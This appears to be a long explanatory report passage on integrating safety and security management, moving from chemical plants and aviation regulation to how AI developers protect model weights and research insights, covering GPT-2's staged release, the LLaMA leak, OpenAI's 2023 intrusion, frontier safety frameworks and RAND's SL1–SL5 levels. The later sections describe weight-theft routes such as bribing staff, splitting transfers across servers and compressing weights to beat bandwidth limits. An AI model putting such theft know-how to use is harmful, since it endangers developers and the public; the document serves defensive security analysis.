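If the failures are independent, the relief valve looks almost dispensable in the ordinary study, because without it the vessel would burst once in 10,000 years. A company might accept that risk to save on maintenance. Under attack, however, the relief valve is the only protection left, so a team that had seen both columns would keep it and would probably also move the shutdown controller into a better protected zone.

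Without a joint study, security assessors often borrow the worst case from the safety study and assume that an attacker could cause it. According to Ylönen and colleagues, this can be wrong, because an attack can have consequences that the safety study didn't consider, and because some dangerous states can't be reached through the control system. The company may then spend money protecting the wrong equipment.

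Process knowledge can also help detect an attack. If a tank is emptying, a report that its level is rising is suspicious even when the message looks normal to a network specialist. Software that simulates the process can raise the alarm when readings don't match the physics. Ylönen and colleagues found that the plants they studied did not commonly use such tools. When they published, nobody had yet tried PHAROS in practice.

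### Starting from the loss

William Young and Nancy Leveson proposed a larger change in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014). A hazard study usually starts from things that go wrong. Young and Leveson start from the losses that the organisation cannot accept, and leave the question of cause until late. For the same vessel, an analysis of this type would run roughly as follows:

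1. Decide which losses are unacceptable, such as deaths, a toxic release or months without production.
2. Describe the states of the plant that could lead to them, such as a vessel above its pressure limit.
3. Draw the control structure, from managers and operators to controllers and valves, with commands going down and information coming back.
4. Ask of each command when it would be unsafe to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Closing the outlet valve is unsafe while the pump is running.
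5. Turn each answer into a constraint. The valve must not close until the pump has stopped.
6. Look for ways in which something or someone could break the constraint. A stuck sensor, a tired operator and a falsified reading all belong here.

Intent matters only at the last step. A mechanical interlock that prevents the valve from closing while the pump runs protects against all three causes, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether the problem belongs to safety or security.

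According to Ylönen, Nissilä and colleagues (2021) in *Integrated Management of Safety and Security Synergies in Seveso plants*, the method's main advantage is that a company can control weaknesses in its own system more easily than threats. This suits operators who know little about the threats they face, since the first five steps require no information about attackers. But the method doesn't show how much protection is enough. A software interlock may work against a stuck sensor but fail against someone who rewrites the software, so the sixth step still needs a person who knows what intruders can do. A large plant also has many commands, and without frequencies or a defined attacker, the team has little basis for deciding which to address first.

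The extended hazard study is probably easier to introduce, because plants already carry out hazard studies and would need to change them only slightly. Young and Leveson's approach seems better for finding dangers where every component works as designed but carries out a harmful command. Either would have given engineers a reason to ask what happens when an intruder controls the shutdown system.

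### What practitioners say about it

VTT, Finland's technical research centre, led a project from 2019 to 2021 on how far companies in Europe manage safety and security together. It looked at Seveso sites, the more than 12,000 sites in the European Union that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. The directive that covers them is named after Seveso, an Italian town where a chemical accident happened in 1976.

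In the 2021 report, Ylönen and colleagues list 21 interviews in Finland and Italy. Eleven were with people from the chemical industry and Seveso sites, five with regulators, three with industry confederations and two with a security service company. The team got no interviews in the Netherlands despite strong efforts. The 2022 article is based on 23 interviews, including seven with regulators, and includes the Netherlands. All but one of the companies were multinationals, so the findings may not apply to small firms.

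Many sites already had a single team for environment, health, safety and security, and some reported safety and security incidents through one system or held joint exercises. But a separate IT department usually handled cybersecurity, sometimes from a head office in another country, and security and process safety analysts often worked independently. Ylönen and colleagues concluded in 2022 that integrated management was "still in its infancy".

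The project also surveyed staff about cybersecurity, but so few replied that the results are only indicative. Those who replied were very confident in their organisations' cybersecurity, and only one said their organisation managed safety and cyber risks together. In an interview, an IT security expert described an exercise in which the companies, the city, the emergency services and the regulator all opened a contaminated email. This is a single account, but it describes the result of a test, whereas the survey recorded people's impressions of their own employers.

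In *Integrating Process Safety and Process Security Risk Management*, Ab Rahim, Reniers and colleagues (2025) report an online survey, carried out in early 2024, of 47 people with experience of the chemical industry, 36 in Malaysia and 11 in the Netherlands. Twenty-nine worked in industry and six each in consultancy, public authorities and academia. Thirty-four (72%) called integrating safety and security risk management useful, 11 were neutral and two did not find it useful. All six consultants were in favour, compared with 19 of the 29 people from industry.

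Respondents ranked lack of knowledge as the biggest barrier, followed by lack of time and money, and then by unwillingness and poor communication between the two teams. One described safety and security as "two different worlds in our organization". They expected training to help most, followed by better communication and then a larger budget. Regulation and technology ranked last both as barriers and as remedies. Yet of six proposed strategies, respondents scored cross-training of safety and security staff lowest and joint risk assessment highest. They may want colleagues to understand the other field well enough to take part in a shared analysis, but not to have to do the other job.

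The questionnaire also set out five conflicts. In an emergency, 87% of respondents would evacuate the site even if that exposed it to intruders. If they suspected an insider, 72% would restrict everyone's access to chemicals, even if that disrupted normal operations. They were more divided over a workspace that safety auditors wanted open and security advisers wanted closed: 43% agreed with the auditors and 34% disagreed. Each question asked people to agree or disagree with one proposed action, and more agreed than disagreed in all five, so part of the result may reflect the wording.

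Ab Rahim and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and asked them to pass the survey on. People who care about integration were presumably more likely to answer. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and that the responses are self-reported opinions. The survey is useful for identifying the obstacles people face, but it can't show whether integrated plants are safer.

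### Aviation makes the link compulsory

The Seveso directive does not explicitly require companies to manage safety and security together. European aviation law comes much closer to requiring this. Two EU regulations, known together as Part-IS, require aviation organisations to manage information security risks that could affect flight safety. The first has applied since 16 October 2025 to organisations including airports and companies that design and build aircraft. The second has applied since 22 February 2026 to airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic control providers and aviation authorities.

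Each organisation needs a management system to assess these risks, detect and respond to incidents, run an internal reporting scheme and report serious cases to its authority. The organisation can choose to build this into its existing safety management system. An organisation that can show that its work poses no such risk to itself or others may obtain an exemption.

Whether a risk falls under Part-IS depends on its possible effect on safety. Suppose an intruder changes the weight figures that a crew uses to calculate take-off speed. IT staff may notice that somebody altered the file, but they need someone from flight operations to see that the aircraft could run out of runway. A theft of passengers' card details might cost the airline more money and still fall outside the rules. The focus on safety gives the two groups a specific question to answer together, which many of the chemical companies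 in the VTT study lacked. The second regulation has applied for less than eight months, so it is too early to know how well this approach works.

### One function or two

People who favour a single function argue that separate teams miss problems that fall between their fields, as the example of the relief valve suggests. Separate teams can also undo each other's work. Ylönen and colleagues give an example from nuclear plants, where safety staff want clear labels on critical components during maintenance so that nobody touches them by mistake, and security staff object that the labels would show a saboteur where to go. A manager responsible for both can weigh the two dangers and decide. Combining audits and equipment also saves money. One respondent in the 2025 survey wanted the same person in charge of safety and security.

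One argument for keeping safety and security as separate functions is expertise. A leading IT specialist is a layperson in process safety, and a process safety specialist is a layperson in IT, so a merged department may contain two groups that still don't understand each other. If its head comes from safety, security may become one more item on a long checklist. Another argument is independence. Two managers who disagree over a locked door have to explain their reasons to each other and perhaps to a superior, whereas one manager can settle the matter quickly without anyone noticing what was given up. The American rule for nuclear plants, section 73.58, leaves the departments as they are and regulates how they deal with each other's changes.

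The need for secrecy is an argument against shared analysis as well as against a merged department. A joint study can show which commands would burst which vessel, so it would be more useful to an attacker than a hazard study or a network plan alone. Fewer people should therefore be allowed to read it, even though more people have to contribute to it.

The VTT researchers strongly support integration but advise against merging the IT and safety departments. In the 2021 report, Ylönen and colleagues recommend permanent forums where both sides work out how a cyberattack could lead to an accident, and want each side to keep developing its specialised knowledge separately. This seems the best reading of the arguments, because most of the case for integration supports joint analysis and a clear way to settle conflicts, and a company can have both without a single department. A small plant with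 one engineer for everything may have no choice but to combine the roles, and the greater danger there is that nobody checks the result independently.

None of these studies compared accidents or successful attacks at plants with a combined safety and security function and plants with separate ones, so outcome data support neither position. Heikkilä and colleagues list many benefits of integration but give no measurements. Their list includes better morale among "staff and students", which suggests that it came from a setting other than a chemical plant.

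Better record-keeping alone would not soon show whether managing safety and security together reduces accidents. The VTT project's review of past attacks found no major accident caused by a cyberattack at a chemical or petrochemical site. If each of 12,000 European sites had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident per year, the expected number over ten years would be 1.2. If integrating safety and security management at every site halved that risk, the expected number would fall to 0.6. The chance of a decade without an accident of this kind would rise from about 30% to about 55%, so such a decade would be only weak evidence that integration had worked.

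An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could give the same plant drawings, with attack routes deliberately included, to joint teams and to pairs of separate teams. They could then count how many of those routes each group finds and how many safety problems its proposed fixes create. The experiment would test the quality of the analysis, but not whether a company acts on it.

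## 2019 to early 2024: open research habits and the first security promises at AI developers

AI developers started with much less security than nuclear and chemical plants had. Many of their researchers came from universities, where people publish their methods and often release their trained models, and several of the companies were fast-moving start-ups. "Safety" mostly meant how a model behaved, such as whether it produced false, biased or dangerous text, and fewer people worried that somebody might steal the model.

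### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model that can write whole passages by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI published a small version that February but withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam.

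Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, remarked the next day that withholding the full model was unusual in a field that shared nearly everything. He found the reaction among academic language researchers largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of wanting publicity.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (roughly, weights) in February to the full 1.5 billion in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company sorted possible attackers into three tiers during that time: people with little skill, people who could build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. It then watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found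 some discussion of misuse, mostly after the first press coverage, but almost no plans and no sign that anyone was carrying them out.

This evidence mainly covered the lower two tiers, because state-backed groups don't discuss their plans on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this and added that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting such groups. OpenAI left these groups largely to governments and specialist companies, but without a design basis threat, it had to decide for itself where its responsibility ended.

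Withholding the model could only delay access to the technology. A group at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI had expected such copies from the start and wanted to give people time to prepare. The delay gave researchers time to study how well people and software could detect machine-written text. Nobody can know whether there would have been more misuse if OpenAI had released everything in February.

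OpenAI also shared the larger versions early with a few outside partners, who agreed not to pass the model on and to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. Solaiman and colleagues noted that every additional partner made a leak more likely. If each partner had a 1% chance of leaking the model (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be about 4% with four partners and about 63% with a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

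### LLaMA gets out

Staged release depends on the developer keeping control between stages. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began.

Meta, a larger company, lost control of its model weights the following year. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered researchers who applied for access a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta presented this as open science and argued that restrictions on large models were holding back work on problems such as bias and misinformation. It also wanted to "prevent misuse", so it approved applicants case by case and allowed only non-commercial research.

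CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan about a week after the announcement. Copies spread through BitTorrent, which lets users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central copy to take down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta said that some people had tried to get around the approval process and stood by its release strategy.

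Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Fraudsters would ignore the licence that honest companies would respect.

In June 2023 two members of the U.S. Senate (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and why it had not let them use the model on Meta's own computers instead. They also wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a son in trouble who needs money, while LLaMA wrote it. A company that hosts its model can correct such a fault for everyone or block an abusive user, but Meta could do neither for copies on other people's computers.

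The senators acknowledged that open models help researchers find and fix weaknesses. Experts cited by VentureBeat saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. The examples of harm from LLaMA were minor at that point. People had used it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down a chatbot based on it because it gave wrong answers. Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science and later launched Llama 2.

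The leak is therefore little evidence of how dangerous LLaMA was, but it matters because Meta could not have reversed it if the model had turned out to be dangerous. Regulators can ground a fleet of aircraft after a crash exposes a fault, but a developer cannot recall weights that are already in circulation, so it has to judge the danger before it has seen how people use the model.

### Open habits inside OpenAI

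Meta had chosen to release LLaMA, but some OpenAI employees worried that outsiders could steal what their company meant to keep private. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had warned top leaders and the board about security even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some staff came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors, according to the November 2026 Reuters report, which NDTV carried.

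OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Anyone with access to it could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on the code-sharing service GitHub and the messaging service Slack. Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often modified for their own use.

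OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights or all of the company's code. It also said it has restricted access to sensitive research and now reviews its tools regularly.

The two accounts are mostly compatible, because the five people described what staff could read and OpenAI's reply concerned what they could not. The reply, as Reuters reported it, does not date the separate repositories, so it is unclear how much they held in 2022. The sources were anonymous and spoke after a year of embarrassing incidents at the company, which may have affected their memories. But the arrangement they described is plausible for a research company. It helps safety because engineers who can read everyone's code can find their colleagues' mistakes, but it also lets a spy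 with the same access read all of that code.

Young companies were probably more vulnerable to insider threats than established ones. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, said that people he had advised at some smaller companies "just haven't thought about it at all". Google and Microsoft had invested in counter-espionage for years but were still vulnerable. In March 2024 the US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for thefts of AI secrets that allegedly began in 2021. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

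### The 2023 intrusion and a disputed dismissal

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The public learned of the break-in more than a year later from a New York Times article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Reuters later reported that the details concerned GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. OpenAI said that the hacker had seen only Slack channels open to all employees.

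OpenAI executives told staff and the board about the hack in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. OpenAI told Jackson that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" (*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, 2024).

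Telling the whole staff fit a good safety culture. The decision not to involve the FBI is harder to defend, because the company relied on its own judgement about who the attacker was despite having a poor view of the threats it faced. Other AI developers also lost the chance to check whether they had the same weakness.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, later sent board members a memo about the risk of Chinese espionage, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to Reuters. He argued that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. Federal and California law prohibited the company from refusing to hire people of certain nationalities as a precaution. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, said the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and would have to work out how to handle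 the risks.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He said the company accused him of leaking other information to outsiders, but he considered the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI said his concerns "did not lead to his separation". It also disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the intrusion and told the board before he joined.

Outsiders can't determine the motive from these statements. Colleagues could tell little more, and some may have concluded that complaining about security was risky. But if he did leak, a company that takes confidentiality seriously could hardly ignore it, even if his warnings were right.

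### Three promises

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the US government (ANSI, 2023). They promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased model weights (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). They would limit access to people whose jobs required it, set up programmes to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

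The companies did not say what counted as an appropriate environment, which attackers it had to withstand, or who would check. The insider programme only had to match the protection each company gave its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protected those secrets badly had to do little. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) likewise found no common set of tests for the separate promise to test models before release.

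The promise was also narrow. It covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not apply to GPT-4. It protected only weights, so it would not have covered the design details that the hacker had copied from OpenAI's messages a few months earlier. A company could also still publish its weights. The government did help developers understand the threats they faced. According to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, it had already briefed leading developers on cybersecurity, and senior officials had warned that China might try to steal their models.

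Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect that September, was the first frontier safety framework, a published policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards and security it must have. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its models of the time at ASL-2, which required protection against "opportunistic attackers". ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. At that level, criminals and other non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the model's weights, and states should be unable to do so "without significant expense".

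By naming the attackers it meant to stop, Anthropic brought its policy closer to a design basis threat than the White House commitments were. It also promised to pause training before a model's capabilities outran its security. For example, if tests showed that a model in training was about to reach ASL-3 while its weights were protected only against opportunists, Anthropic would have to stop until its security had caught up.

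The wording still left room for judgement, because a million dollars is a significant expense for a criminal gang but a trivial one for a large state. Anthropic also left ASL-4 undefined, promising that before training any ASL-3 model it would decide what would trigger ASL-4. It candidly compared the approach to "building the airplane while flying it". Leaving the level undefined was probably unavoidable for systems that did not yet exist, but it meant that the company would write the stricter rules while under commercial pressure to train the next model.

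OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. A model could be released only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place. Any model that scored high or critical before safeguards needed security "appropriately tailored" to prevent theft. Using two scores makes sense because the safeguards would not stay in place if the model were stolen.

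In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework but found it "very vague" in several places. The security promise is a good example, since "appropriately tailored" specifies neither an attacker nor a measure. Both companies have since replaced these first versions, and twelve developers had such policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

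The wording of these promises determines what an outsider could test. To check Anthropic's ASL-3 promise, a tester could assemble a team with roughly the skills and budget of a criminal group and have it try to reach the weights. A tester working only from OpenAI's sentence would first have to decide what kind of attacker to imitate.

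## 2024 to 2026: grading the protection of model weights

In May 2024, the report *Securing AI Model Weights* gave developers and testers a common scale for saying which attackers a system should withstand. Researchers at RAND, a US public policy think tank, wrote it with a co-author from the security company Pattern Labs. They described five classes of attacker and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each should stop.

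| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for a single operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
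| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Like a design basis threat, the scale describes attackers by their numbers, skills and money. But RAND left the choice of level to each developer, much as IEC 62443 leaves it to the owner of a chemical plant. The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL1 to SL2 and from SL3 to SL4, but a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3 and from SL4 to SL5.

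### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to the weights

The report lists 38 attack vectors, or techniques that help a thief reach or extract the weights. Four of its nine categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using other people's credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five cover eavesdropping and similar ways into data or networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, attacks through staff who are bribed, pressured or planted, and attacks specific to AI, such as distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

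For each vector and each class of attacker, RAND put the chance of success in one of five bands. Six of the 38 rows show the range:

| Technique | Amateur | Lone professional | Criminal group or insider | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a flaw that already has a patch | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Finding a flaw in the machine-learning software | under 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
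| Bribing staff | under 20% | under 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | under 20% | under 20% | under 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | under 20% | under 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Military takeover | under 20% | under 20% | under 20% | under 20% | 20–40% |

Twenty of the 38 techniques in the table give a top-priority state operation a better than 80% chance of success, while only ten give an amateur a better than 20% chance.

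RAND also used the bands to help decide which measures belong at which level. Each measure goes into the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the technique it counters. Criminal groups exceed that threshold with bribery, so insider-threat programmes start at SL3. RAND counts eight techniques that only states can realistically use, but nine rows of its table fit that description.

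Cloud services and office software already provide most of the measures that RAND (2024) assigned to SL1. SL2 adds the industry's usual good practice throughout the company. The weights stay on servers, never on laptops, and outside testers look for security gaps. SL2 does not cover insiders, so they remain one of the biggest risks. At SL3, few people can access the weights, and those who can must work through software that makes copying difficult.

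SL4 requires hardware protections as well as software. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing protects the weights even while chips are computing with them. At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except when the company is using them to serve customers, and nobody enters the room unsupervised. RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024 because some of the equipment did not exist yet.

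The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Extra layers add little protection if they aren't really independent. For example, if a single administrator can switch off six of the eight, an attacker who controls that administrator's account has to get past only two.

### Where the estimates came from

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. The rest were six government specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The researchers asked them for scores, showed them provisional results, invited corrections and held workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores therefore represent what RAND calls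 a "center of mass" of opinion rather than averages.

The table is weak evidence for any particular score, because people who see a provisional score tend to stay close to it and the table doesn't show how many experts supported each one. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states. They disagreed about basic matters on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

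The scores apply to attacks on an average technology company at SL1, so "over 80%" is not a state's chance of stealing from a well-defended AI developer. Success also means only that the attacker has taken one useful step towards the weights. If a theft takes three independent steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole theft succeeds about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

Repeated attempts, by contrast, raise the overall chance of a theft, but the bands are too wide to show by how much. "Under 20%" could mean a 3% chance of success per attempt or a 0.1% chance. If 50 amateurs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78% at 3% per attempt and 5% at 0.1%.

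RAND suspects that its scores are too low for the strongest attackers, because most state operations never become public. That may well be right, but the same secrecy prevents anyone from checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, so there are no confirmed thefts to compare with the scores. The ranking of attackers within each row is probably sound, but the percentages are better read as a summary of what informed people believed in 2024.

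### A list of controls for SL3

In 2024, RAND named several measures that developers should take first, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and hiring outsiders to attack the system as a test. None was in wide use, though RAND thought all of them feasible within a year. More than two years later, on 25 August 2026, RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which proposes 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that criminal groups and insiders could plausibly use. RAND designed the controls to be introduced in stages over six to twelve months.

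The controls are adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This makes the standard much easier to audit than the 2024 report, because an auditor who knows the catalogue can check each control separately.

But the number of controls in place is a poor measure of how secure a developer is. A developer with 261 of the 262 controls may have left open the route that an informed attacker would choose, as in the example of the ten routes into a building. RAND itself had warned in 2024 that a prescriptive list can draw attention away from an organisation's own weak points. The list seems most useful as a first pass, before a team of about ten professionals tries to break in.

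### Security that rises with capability

RAND did not say which level a given model needs. Anthropic answered that question for its own models in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025:

| What the model can do | Security it needs |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 |
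| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop such weapons | Expected to be ASL-4 |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 |

Anthropic tests a model fully when it is notably more capable than the last one tested, or when six months of improvements have accumulated. If the tests can't show that the model is well below a threshold, the company must act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic applied this rule later in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it.

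If the required security isn't ready, the company may use a quicker substitute that gives the same assurance, such as an isolated network for the weights. If no substitute works, it must delete the weights and pause training of any model at least as capable until the full standard is in place. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision and share it with the board. The standard also calls for independent checks, but no outsider can overrule the decision.

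ASL-3 covers activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with known methods. It excludes states that single out Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups with comparable means. It also excludes employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

The last exclusion makes ASL-3 narrower than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. RAND's example of an SL3 insider is a senior member of the research team, who would probably have such access.

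Anthropic left out targeted attacks by states because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to what states can already do. This makes sense for a state that has its own weapons laboratories and keeps the stolen model to itself. It doesn't justify excluding employees, because an engineer with access could sell the weights to people with basic technical training, who are the threshold's main concern. A better defence of that exclusion is that stopping a trusted engineer is very hard and Anthropic said it was working on the problem.

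One of the ASL-3 measures does apply to trusted engineers. Two people have to authorise access to the weights, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. Careless approval is probably more common, especially when a team is busy.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie security to capability, but in different terms. OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, kept only two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI listed types of security controls, such as access management and audits, but did not tie them to one of RAND's levels.

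Google DeepMind used RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. For help with biological weapons, Google DeepMind therefore aimed to stop lone professionals, while Anthropic aimed to stop criminal groups. The companies may have had good reasons to differ, but a thief seeking that capability would presumably start with the less protected developer.

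### Two terabytes through a narrow connection

Another ASL-3 measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It uses the fact that frontier models are very large. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. The time a thief needs to send it out depends on the speed of the connection:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
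| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

At a gigabit a second, a thief could copy the weights overnight. At a megabit a second, the transfer would take half a year, giving the security team that long to notice it. A limit on transfer speed can therefore be useful without stopping theft outright, as long as someone is monitoring transfers.

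The limit has to apply to the whole system, though. If it applies to each of 100 servers separately, a thief who controls all of them can send a hundredth of the file from each and finish in less than two days.

A limit on outgoing data also has to leave enough bandwidth for customers. Suppose each reader receives 50 words a second at six bytes a word, or 2,400 bits a second. One megabit a second serves about 400 readers at a time, so a service with 100,000 simultaneous readers needs 240 megabits a second. A thief who diverted 1% of that traffic could send the whole model in 77 days.

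The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some called them extremely useful and said they would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and harmful. Judging by the numbers, the two sides may have had different systems in mind. A tight limit is easy to work under for a research cluster that rarely sends data outside, but much harder for a popular public service.

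*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes protecting busy services by checking that a server's outputs really are the model's answers, which leaves a thief less room to hide stolen data in them. The aim is to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. However, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that thieves could shrink the weights considerably before sending them, so a network limit delays theft less than the table suggests. Network limits also can't stop someone from walking out with a disk, which is why SL4 also bans unauthorised devices.

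### Secrets that fit on a page

Limiting outgoing data does almost nothing to protect a short secret. A 20-kilobyte description of a new training method takes a sixth of a second to send at one megabit per second, and an employee can also remember it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues published in July 2026, applied the five attacker classes to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper.

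These insights can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A rival who stole a year of progress could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power. Unlike stolen weights, which provide a single model ready for use, a stolen method can improve every later model, although the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it.

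Insights are harder to protect than weights because they exist in so many places. A training method may be in code, in a slide presentation, in chat messages and in the heads of 30 people. The hacker who read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 took this kind of material without reaching the weights. Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. Participants in RAND's workshop said somebody could give away the core of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a conversation at a party.

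The report lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new, including reading over somebody's shoulder, drawing information out of staff in conversation, and learning it from former employees. Amateurs could exploit some of the 44, mostly because of defenders' mistakes, such as exposed passwords. Internal AI tools can also leak information, since a coding assistant with access to all the code may show engineers work they don't have permission to see.

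The main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the second of the report's five levels, teams informally share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with their own access lists. The fourth requires staff to report relationships and follow strict travel rules. The fifth bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments and includes living quarters on site.

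These measures would probably hinder a research company more than locking up its weights would, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, and compartments keep those ideas apart. The 20 experts consulted mostly agreed that strong protection against states was necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the expense. Experts with an intelligence background considered shielded rooms and similar measures essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were. Their scores deserve the same caution as those of 2024, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a five-point scale from yes-or-no answers.

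The report takes no position on which insights a developer should keep secret. That is sensible, because some insights make AI safer or help other researchers, and a company that hides everything loses those benefits.

### Who should pay for SL5

For nuclear plants, the design basis threat defines where the operator's responsibility ends and the state's begins. RAND's scale has no such dividing line, which leaves the question open at its higher levels. At SL5, a private company would have to withstand an attack by 1,000 specialists with a budget of up to $1 billion, and RAND said in 2024 that this would probably require help from the national security community.

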